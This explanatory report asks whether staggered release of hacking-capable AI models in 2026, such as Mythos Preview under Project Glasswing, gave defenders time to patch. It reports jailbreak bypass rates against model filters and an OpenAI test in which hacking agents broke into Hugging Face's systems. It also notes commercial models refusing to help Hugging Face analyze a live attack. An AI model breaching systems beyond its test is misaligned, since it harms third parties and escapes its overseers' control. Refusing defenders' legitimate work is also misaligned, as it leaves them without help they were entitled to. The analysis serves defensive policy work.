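# Does releasing weaker AI models first give defenses time to mature?

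## What staggered release is and what it has to achieve

Staggered release means releasing AI capabilities in steps rather than all at once. A developer may release a weaker model before a stronger one, or give a few chosen users access to a model before releasing it to the public. The usual argument for staggered release is that the delay gives everyone else time to prepare for what the model can do, especially how criminals and hostile states could use it.

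In a prominent case on April 7, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical account by Anthropic's own testers, gave the aim as letting defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models become widely available. The UK's AI Security Institute ran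 its own tests, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* it also judged the model a step up from earlier ones.

In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that defending the world's computer infrastructure might take years, and that AI capabilities would probably advance substantially within months. If both estimates are right, a lead of a few months lets defenders finish only part of the job, and it matters a lot which part they finish. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that, as of the day of the announcement, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws the model had found. Some of that delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming the maintainers.

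### Three forms of release

In a *weaker-first release*, the public gets a less capable model before a more capable one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2, which it published in four sizes over nine months. Anthropic also did this when it released Claude Opus 4.7 about a week after announcing Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos and had filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic had also experimented with reducing its hacking abilities during training. The company wanted to test the filters with real users before relying on them for a model as strong as Mythos. So the developer's own safeguards were the main defense that matured in the meantime. Software makers and hospitals could also practice on the weaker model, but only if they chose to.

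A *defender-first release* gives chosen defenders a model before anyone else gets the same model. Project Glasswing is an example. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) estimates that firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it. This form of release aims directly to give defenders a *head start*, which is the time between when defenders can use a capability and when attackers can use an equivalent one.

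In a *safeguarded release*, the model is public, but filters block or divert its dangerous uses. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, this way on June 9, 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and send them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer. This protects against misuse only as long as the filters work. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past the filters), but the UK institute made progress toward one in a brief first attempt.

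Developers can combine these forms, and the June release did. The model behind Fable 5 also went to the members of Project Glasswing, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. The defenders' head start did not end on June 9, though. Attackers could now reach the model, but to get the abilities that mattered to them, they had to get past the filters or find a *substitute*, which is any other model or route that gives roughly the withheld capability.

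### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

Most of the evidence on whether head starts work comes from software security, and the vocabulary is easiest to learn by following a single flaw, invented here as an example. A manufacturer builds hospital scanners that use a free software library to decode medical images. Because of a mistake in the library, a malformed image file makes the program write data outside the memory set aside for it.

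The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. To use it, an attacker also needs an *exploit*, as Epoch AI, a research group, explains in an analysis of Mythos Preview. An exploit is the working code or method that takes advantage of the flaw, which here means a file that makes the scanner's computer run the attacker's commands. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was one of Anthropic's primary reasons for restricting the model in April 2026.

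On day 0 a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the library's maintainers. In this practice, which security people call *coordinated disclosure*, the finder keeps the details private so that the developer can prepare a fix. Someone also requests a CVE identifier, a number in the international public record of disclosed vulnerabilities. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* describes the record as a dictionary that the nonprofit MITRE has maintained since 1999, with entries from authorized companies and researchers around the world. While the flaw is still secret, the record may hold little more than a reserved number. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) limit the catalog to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so the number of CVEs lags the number of flaws found.

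For over a decade, Google's researchers let the developer decide how long they should keep a flaw secret. They were unhappy with the results, because many repairs took more than six months and some never came. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, now uses a 90-day deadline instead (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the developer ships a repair in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later, which gives users a month to install it. If the developer misses the deadline, the team publishes the details anyway, with up to 14 days' grace when a repair is imminent. Since the team introduced the grace period in February 2015, developers have met these terms for about 97 percent of the flaws it reported. The team still uses the 90-day deadline, and lists flaws that it reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. Anthropic set a limit of 90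 plus 45 days for its Mythos findings.

Say the library's maintainers publish a *patch*, a software change that removes the vulnerability, on day 70. The scanner manufacturer then has to fit the new version of the library into its product, test it and ship an update, which it does on day 130. The hospital has to wait until it can take the scanner out of service, and installs the update on day 190. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the wait between a supplier's repair and its arrival in finished products the "upstream patch gap", and says that for the user, the flaw stays open until the update is on their own device. Safety therefore depends on *coverage*, the share of affected systems on which the patch or another defense is in place, which is still zero among scanners on day 70.

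The patch also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the new code with the old. Google Project Zero considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure. A flaw that is known but not yet widely patched is called an *N-day*. Turning one into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks, but Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview do it unaided, starting from a CVE identifier and a reference to the code change. So anyone can look up the scanner's weakness during the 120 days between the patch and the hospital's update, and AI has made that period more dangerous.

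If a criminal had found the flaw independently and used it on day 40, it would have been a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that attackers use before its public disclosure. Definitions vary, which affects how to read the numbers. Anthropic applies the word to any flaw previously unknown to the software's developers, so the thousands of zero-days in its announcement are discoveries, not attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts only flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch existed.

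### Why restriction only buys time

Coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start on one flaw at a time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on AI release, argues that a powerful model erodes this head start when attackers and defenders get it at the same time, and that the decision about timing then passes to the company that built the model. This raises the question of why the company should not withhold the model permanently.

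The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the price of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the price of matching any given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She separates two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns whichever systems are the most advanced, and regulators can follow those systems because they need enormous computing clusters. A *fixed-capability target* concerns one ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, and that ability gets cheaper every year. Misuse is mostly a fixed-capability problem. Toner compares it to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a plot of land, and enforcement becomes more invasive and less effective.

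Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model files against theft and building safeguards into the models. Toner does not reject those measures but thinks they can only postpone the day when a capability becomes common. Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, when society knows what is coming and can prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by pushing back its end, for instance by delaying openly downloadable versions, and forecasters can make it start earlier by recognizing sooner that a capability is on its way.

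An adaptation buffer is related to a head start but differs from it. A buffer can exist even when no defender has the new model, because hospitals, for example, can improve their backups in response to a warning. A head start can end before the buffer does if one capable state builds or steals an equivalent model long before ordinary criminals can get one.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reached a similar position a year before Toner. They use *societal adaptation* to mean reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability while taking as fixed how far it has spread. They too cite falling costs. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They also give reasons that don't depend on falling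 costs. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and small teams can strip the safeguards from an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can also steal or leak models meant to stay private. Restrictions block good uses along with bad ones, so a filter that hinders a bioterrorist may also hinder a virologist.

They instead sort defensive work by when it interrupts the harm. Avoidance makes an attack harder or less worthwhile for the attacker, defense makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterward. In the hospital example, these might be prosecuting the gangs that extort hospitals, updating the scanner, and keeping a second scanner on a separate network. Only the update requires someone to have found the flaw. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend staged release, because all of this work takes time.

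Neither argument shows that the time will be long enough. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already everywhere much better at hacking. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) list drawbacks of waiting: delayed benefits, claims about a model that outsiders cannot check, and a sharp divide between organizations with access and those without. They think restricted access is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to turn models into working tools and get those tools to the defenders who need them most.

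### The test

The head start from a staggered release works only if defenders finish protecting systems before attackers get an equivalent capability, and only if the protection still holds against the next model.

The first condition compares two lengths of time. Let $L$ be the length of the lead, and let $D(c)$ be the time that defenders need, from the day they get the capability, to protect a share $c$ of the affected systems. Then the head start is long enough for that level of coverage when

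$$D(c) \le L.$$

Suppose the researcher in the invented case found the flaw with a restricted model on the first day of access, and attackers got an equally good model on day 120. The library's maintainers finished on day 70, with 50 days to spare, but the hospital finished on day 190, which was 70 days too late. The same release gave the maintainers enough time but not the hospital, so a figure for $D$ means little without the coverage it refers to.

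The length of the lead depends on what substitutes attackers can get, and people were disputing it within days of the Glasswing announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, reported that the security firm AISLE had used freely downloadable models to detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. AISLE had shown those models the sections of code that contained the flaws, which removes much of the difficulty, so the result does not establish that attackers already had an equivalent. It does show that researchers need to define "equivalent" before they can measure $L$.

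The lead also differs between defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on releasing open-weight models, treats the time that defenders themselves need to find an adequate substitute as something to measure. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to analyze the traces of a live attack. Commercial models refused to help, so the company used GLM 5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. A defender in that position gets no head start from the restricted model and may even be behind an attacker who uses an unfiltered one.

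The same paper distinguishes having a capability from having protection in place. A defender can get the capability in an afternoon, when a developer switches on access, but protection takes the whole sequence that the scanner went through. *The Oracle's Gambit* argues that these extra steps put defenders at a disadvantage even when both sides have the same model, since faster AI shortens only some of them. But attackers must also choose targets, get in, stay in and avoid detection, so $D(c) \le L$ is a little stricter than it needs to be, and a hospital that finishes a week late may well still be protected in time.

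The remaining quantity is how well protection carries over to a stronger model. Carlini and colleagues took vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found in the Firefox browser and asked models to turn them into working exploits, in a test setup without the browser's outer layers of protection. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a defender who relied on that gap would have had to reconsider within weeks. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already patched all of these flaws in the browser's next version, and the patches protected people who had installed it equally well against both models.

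## How soon attackers get the same capability

The lead $L$ ends when attackers get an adequate substitute, and there are several ways to get one. A rival laboratory may release an equally good model, or somebody may publish one with open weights. Attackers may steal the original or train a copy on its answers. If the developer has put out a safeguarded version, they may get past the filters, and sooner or later the developer may sell the full model to everyone. Only the fastest route counts. If $T_j$ is the time until route $j$ opens, then

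$$L = \min_j T_j.$$

The developer chooses its own release date and can spend money on filters and on guarding the model file, but it can't control other laboratories' schedules. $L$ also varies among attackers, since states have ways to get the capability that small gangs lack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* builds its formal model on this difference.

### The releases of 2026

In 2026 the strongest hacking abilities reached different groups on different dates:

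| Date | Release or restriction | Who could use its full hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| March | First partners start using Mythos Preview | Anthropic's launch partners |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Launch partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | Vetted security professionals |
| May | OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work | Registered organizations |
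| June 2 | Anthropic expands Project Glasswing | About 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members | Glasswing members |
| Mid-June | US government limits Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens; Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | US citizens with access to Mythos 5 |
| June 16 | Chinese company Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 with open weights | Anyone |
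| July 16 | Chinese company Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3 | Anyone, once the weights came out |
| August 7 | OpenAI pauses some work on its next model, Astra | OpenAI |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | Vetted partners, then anyone about two weeks later |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra to the public | A small group of testers |

Mosk points out that, by Anthropic's account, many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it in April. Those partners therefore had a longer head start than the announcement date suggests, and the organizations that joined in June had a shorter one.

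### What the public got from Fable 5 and Astra

Fable 5 came out 63 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but its filters kept the public from gaining the withheld ability then. A criminal who asked Fable 5 for help with an attack reached at best the weaker Opus 4.8, which had been on sale since May 28 and had its own restrictions on high-risk hacking requests.

Opus 4.8 scores far below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, 38.1 to 57.2, according to the figures Mosk cites. Carnegie Mellon University developed the test, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses it. The test covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model is given a known flaw and tries to turn it into an attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running commands of its own choice. As long as the filters held, Fable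 5's users had Opus 4.8's level of capability on this test.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that within a week of the release, the US government had restricted both new models to citizens and Anthropic had suspended Fable 5. This cut short the best test so far of whether a released model's filters can withstand months of determined attempts to bypass them. The suspension also showed that a developer can withdraw a model after release if it runs on the developer's own computers.

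OpenAI's handling of Astra followed a different order. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

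OpenAI spent those 27 days on safeguards and on its own security, partly because agents in one of its earlier hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face's systems. No large group of outside defenders was using Astra to repair software during that time, so defenders didn't get a head start like Glasswing's. Their head start began around the public release. A small group of testers got Astra's advanced hacking functions first, and wider access was to follow through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for defenders.

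Everyone else got a version that refuses more. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's collection of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that accounts the company considers risky get a stricter version of the model. The 91.5 percent measures only one layer of protection, and separate classifiers and monitoring provide more. But the test used attacks that OpenAI already had in its collection. An attacker who finds a new method can keep using it until OpenAI notices, so a refusal rate doesn't show how many months attackers will need to get the same capability.

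### Rival laboratories

OpenAI had a model close to Mythos Preview almost at once, at least by some measures. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.5 on the same expert-level hacking exercises as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 52.4 percent. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both date from April, so Anthropic's lead over its main competitor on these exercises lasted a few weeks at most.

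On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, well below Mythos Preview's 57.2. Epoch AI attributes the discrepancy to the age of the tests. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, so those tests could show little difference. Newer, harder tests revealed a gap in building exploits. Mythos Preview also did better on an academic benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities, which Mosk cites too, building working exploits for 157 of them, compared with 120 for GPT-5.5.

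The gap did not last long. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), by June 23, eleven weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and the updated model outperformed even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

The rival's equal model did not by itself give criminals the ability. Both companies require organizations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits, so a rival's model ends the head start only if the rival is less careful about who gets it. But a second model creates more places where something can go wrong, because two companies now have to vet their customers properly and protect their model files. One company's decision to wait also no longer determines when the public gets the capability.

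### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models matter more for ordinary attackers, since no company controls their access to the model. In July 2026, UK AISI published its first public measurement of the delay, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The testers give an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, find the earlier closed model that did about equally well, and count the months between the two release dates.

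The evaluation used two kinds of task. The 70 narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as taking apart a program to see how it works, and range in difficulty from technically trained beginner to expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each one. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, performed as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

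The second kind of task is a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

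The institute puts the lag at four to seven months overall, compared with six to ten for open-weight models from January to September 2025. An open model can lag by more than seven months, as DeepSeek's result on the test range shows. The testers regard the test ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because they have fewer ranges, and because a model that stalls halfway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. They also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated these models slightly.

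A lag in months says nothing directly about the difference in ability, which depends on how fast the leaders are moving. In February 2026 the same institute estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the estimate. At that pace, a model that is $m$ months behind can handle tasks shorter by a factor of

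$$2^{m/4.7},$$

which is about 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came in well above the trend, so being four months behind them meant a larger difference than being four months behind Opus 4.6. For the same reason UK AISI warned against using its result to predict when open models would repeat the April jump. Someone who ignored the warning and added four to seven months to April 7 would have expected a match between August 7 and November 7.

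### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

Claims that another model had matched Mythos began in June, when SecureWorld's *Alert* described GLM-5.2 as equal to it at finding bugs. The *Alert* took this as evidence that restricting American models does not slow the spread of their abilities. But AISLE's test in April had already suggested that finding bugs was not the hardest of Mythos's abilities to match. GLM-5.2 was far behind at building exploits, scoring 21.4 on ExploitBench, less than half of Mythos Preview's score.

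Kimi K3 came closer in July, and its weights were released afterwards, as TechInformed confirms. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. It did not reach the last stage, running commands of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April and completed it in three of ten, while Opus 4.6 had averaged 16. On this range, then, Kimi K3 performed roughly as well as the best American model had in February, more than five months earlier. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3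 was much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open models but had no verified solutions on the hardest set of problems.

GLM-5.3 is the serious candidate for giving attackers the same capability. Z.ai announced it on August 14, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* lists the company's self-reported scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at detecting vulnerabilities, about the same as Mythos 5 at 83.8. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, far below Mythos 5's 78.0 but within three points of Mythos Preview's score in the figures Mosk cites.

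| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights | ExploitBench score | Average steps in The Last Ones (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February 5 | Closed | – | 16 |
| Mythos Preview | April 7 | Closed | 57.2 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Closed | 40.7 | – |
| Mythos 5 | June 9 | Closed | 78.0 (reported by Z.ai) | – |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | Open | 21.4 or 24 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | Open | 32 | 17 |
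| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | Open | 54.4 (reported by Z.ai) | – |
| Astra | September 3 | Closed | 100 (reported by OpenAI) | – |

A three-point gap is too small to separate two models here, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 in Mosk's figures and 24 in the joint government assessment. Developers may also test their own models under favorable conditions, so it helps that others saw a large jump too. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

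In September 2026, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Glasswing had given defenders a head start before attackers had similarly capable models, and that such models had now arrived. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a cheap open competitor as dangerous. But the company was also admitting that the main benefit of its restriction had run out, which it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

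Epoch AI's data support a more cautious answer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combines several hacking tests into one index, on which GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August was January or February, when the best public model was Opus 4.6 or something weaker. GLM-5.3 had not matched Mythos Preview on this index.

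Both findings can be right. GLM-5.3 may be unusually good at the skill that ExploitBench measures, and its score may also be higher because the test is old. OpenAI worried that Astra got a perfect result because the test's flaws and solutions had appeared in its training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 flaws that became public later, between June and August. GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, so its training data could also have included more published solutions. The fairest reading is that in late August, a little under five months after the April announcement, the open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits from known flaws, but not at hacking in general.

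Despite this near-match, GLM-5.3 was still considerably behind the newest closed models. Astra, released within about a week of GLM-5.3's weights, could independently find previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combine them into complete attacks. Defenders with access to Astra therefore gained a new head start as their previous one was ending.

### From a test score to an attack

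A model that matches another's benchmark score may still be unable to attack a hospital. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw that someone else has found. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, the designers have ensured that a path to the goal exists, and nobody watches for intruders or responds to alarms. The government testers concluded from Kimi K3's one success that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it access and told it to attack. Breaking into a well-run bank would require considerably more capability.

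AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. No openly available model had done better in the firm's tests. Succeeding at least once is a low bar for a product, but it may be enough for a criminal, who can try many hospitals and needs to breach only one. In UK AISI's tests, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro also got the least far. In a real network, each failed attempt also risks setting off an alarm, which the test ranges do not penalize.

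Some attacks do not require a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 against six recent versions of the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for its security fixes before the fixed browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked out the underlying flaws from these fixes and built an attack that could read files and steal passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious page. The model did this without human help, using about $1,000 of computing.

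This was real software with about 200 million users, and Epoch AI's index puts the model half a year behind the leaders. Its task was easier than Mythos Preview's in April, because the repair shows where to look. But an attacker would have the same help against the invented hospital scanner from day 70 on. So $L$ has to refer to a particular type of attack. The lead in finding unknown flaws in well-tested software may still have been running in the autumn of 2026, but the lead in exploiting repairs that users had not yet installed was over by August at the latest.

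There is less evidence on how many attackers can use such a model. Epoch AI's experimenters knew how to set up the model and what to ask it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted in June that attackers' skills were lagging behind the tools. Some were learning, though. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

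*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a short staggered release, in which Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model before publishing the weights. Even the library's maintainers in the scanner example would have needed longer, since they took 70 days. Once the weights were public, the model's built-in refusals offered little protection. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Z.ai also cannot suspend GLM-5.3 the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5.

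### Copying and theft

Rivals can shorten the delay by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Sources disagree on how much this helps with hacking. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, quoted in Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), said that unauthorized copies look comparable on selected tests but do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic thinks this had stopped being reliably true a few months earlier, and gives the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. In July, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on exploits.

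That explanation is plausible, because distillation requires another model's answers as training data. American companies filter the requests that would produce working exploits, and almost nobody outside the selected organizations could send such requests to Mythos Preview. If the explanation is right, a restriction would slow copying as well as direct misuse. But a laboratory with less computing power might show the same weakness without having copied anything, and GLM-5.3's jump a month later suggests that the weakness did not last.

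Theft would be much faster. Someone who steals the model file has the capability the same day, without filters, and a government that succeeded would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. The measured lags cannot include theft, because testers count from one public release to the next. For the best-equipped states, four to seven months is therefore closer to a maximum than an estimate. OpenAI's precautions against theft of Astra included encrypting saved copies of the model and isolating the computers it ran on. Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to organizations it had chosen also addressed this risk. Each additional organization with access gives thieves another possible way in, although a customer who can only send requests to a model does not hold the file.

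### Does announcing a capability speed up rivals?

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview showed every competitor that such a model was possible and that governments and banks cared about it. If that made rivals hurry, the announcement shortened the head start it was meant to create. Some evidence suggests that rivals did hurry. Axios reported that Z.ai's founder promised in June to have a rival to Fable by the end of the year, and by August Chinese laboratories were training their open models specifically to get better at hacking. The 129 days between April 7 and the announcement of GLM-5.3 would have been long enough for that kind of additional training.

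The opposing view is that rivals would have developed the same capability at about the same time anyway. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to hack. According to Mosk, the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater independence, and every large laboratory was already working on both because customers pay for them. Z.ai similarly said that GLM-5.3's hacking skills emerged during the later stages of training.

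The dates support this view for the laboratories closest behind. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, too soon to be a response to it. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, only 17 days after the Mythos announcement. V4 was five months behind the leaders on the UK institute's narrow tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025, so the gap had begun to close before anyone could have reacted to Mythos. The dates do not settle the question for GLM-5.3, and the announcement may well have led Z.ai to give hacking higher priority. That could have brought the August result forward by weeks or a few months, but nobody has measured the effect, and measuring it would be hard without knowing what Z.ai had planned in March.

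Secrecy would have had a drawback too, because it would have delayed the start of Toner's adaptation buffer. If Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with its partners and told nobody else, a hospital would have had no reason to speed up its updates in April, and OpenAI would still have released GPT-5.5 that month.

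## How long it takes to find, fix and install

For exploits built from known flaws, the lead that began in April 2026 lasted about 140 days. Whether that was long enough depends on $D(c)$, the time defenders need to protect a share $c$ of the affected systems. That includes the time to discover the flaw, confirm it is real, and write, test, ship and install a patch. Different people do most of these steps, and AI has shortened the early steps much more than installation.

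### Discovery and confirmation

Finding a flaw used to take far longer than fixing it or installing the fix. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reported in *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that a flaw typically went undetected for 218 weeks, or just over four years. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) reports that Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, had existed for more than eight years before its disclosure in 2021.

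AI can now search a large program in hours. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), by the software security company Chainguard, describes a six-hour run in which Mythos found more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project. Most of the flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

Next, the developer's security team, or the volunteers who maintain an open-source project, must confirm that a report describes a real flaw. The difficulty depends on the kind of flaw. A memory error usually makes the program crash, so a model can check its own finding with almost no effort. Mosk contrasts memory errors with missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm because somebody has to know who was supposed to have permission. Memory errors made up about 17 percent of the flaws published between January 2024 and September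 2026. Automatic tests can confirm some other kinds of flaw too, but someone who understands what the program is for still has to check many reports.

AI has slowed this step for some projects because it produces reports faster than people can read them. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* lists the curl project and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty among the programs that closed because they received too many reports.

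### Writing, testing and shipping the patch

Before AI could help, developers often took weeks to write a patch. *Talos* (2017), a paper on temporary workarounds, found that patches came an average of about a month and a half after disclosure. Developers patched 43 percent of the flaws within a week but took more than 30 days to patch a third of them. When a patch took more than a day to create, developers spent 89 percent of that time constructing it, and nine of the flaws needed two to six attempts. A large study cited in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) found similar delays, with 26.4 percent of the flaws still lacking a patch 30 days after disclosure.

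Chainguard thinks AI has largely solved the problem of writing fixes. Its Athena project has taken in more than 40,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches since June 2026, and the company says the bottleneck was disclosing flaws responsibly, never writing fixes. But that is only about one patch for every 20 findings, so it's hard to tell whether the rest would be as easy to fix. Mosk has better evidence for large firms. Companies with access to Mythos Preview took no longer to fix flaws than before, even though their disclosures jumped. But these companies employ large security teams, and a volunteer with the same model might not keep up.

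Testing is harder to speed up. A bad update can do more damage than the flaw it fixes. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update in July 2024 crashed computers around the world and disrupted airports. Developers test a patch with their own product, and then a bank or hospital has to test it again with the other systems it runs. AI can write tests and read the results, but it can't shorten a trial that has to run for two weeks on a hospital ward.

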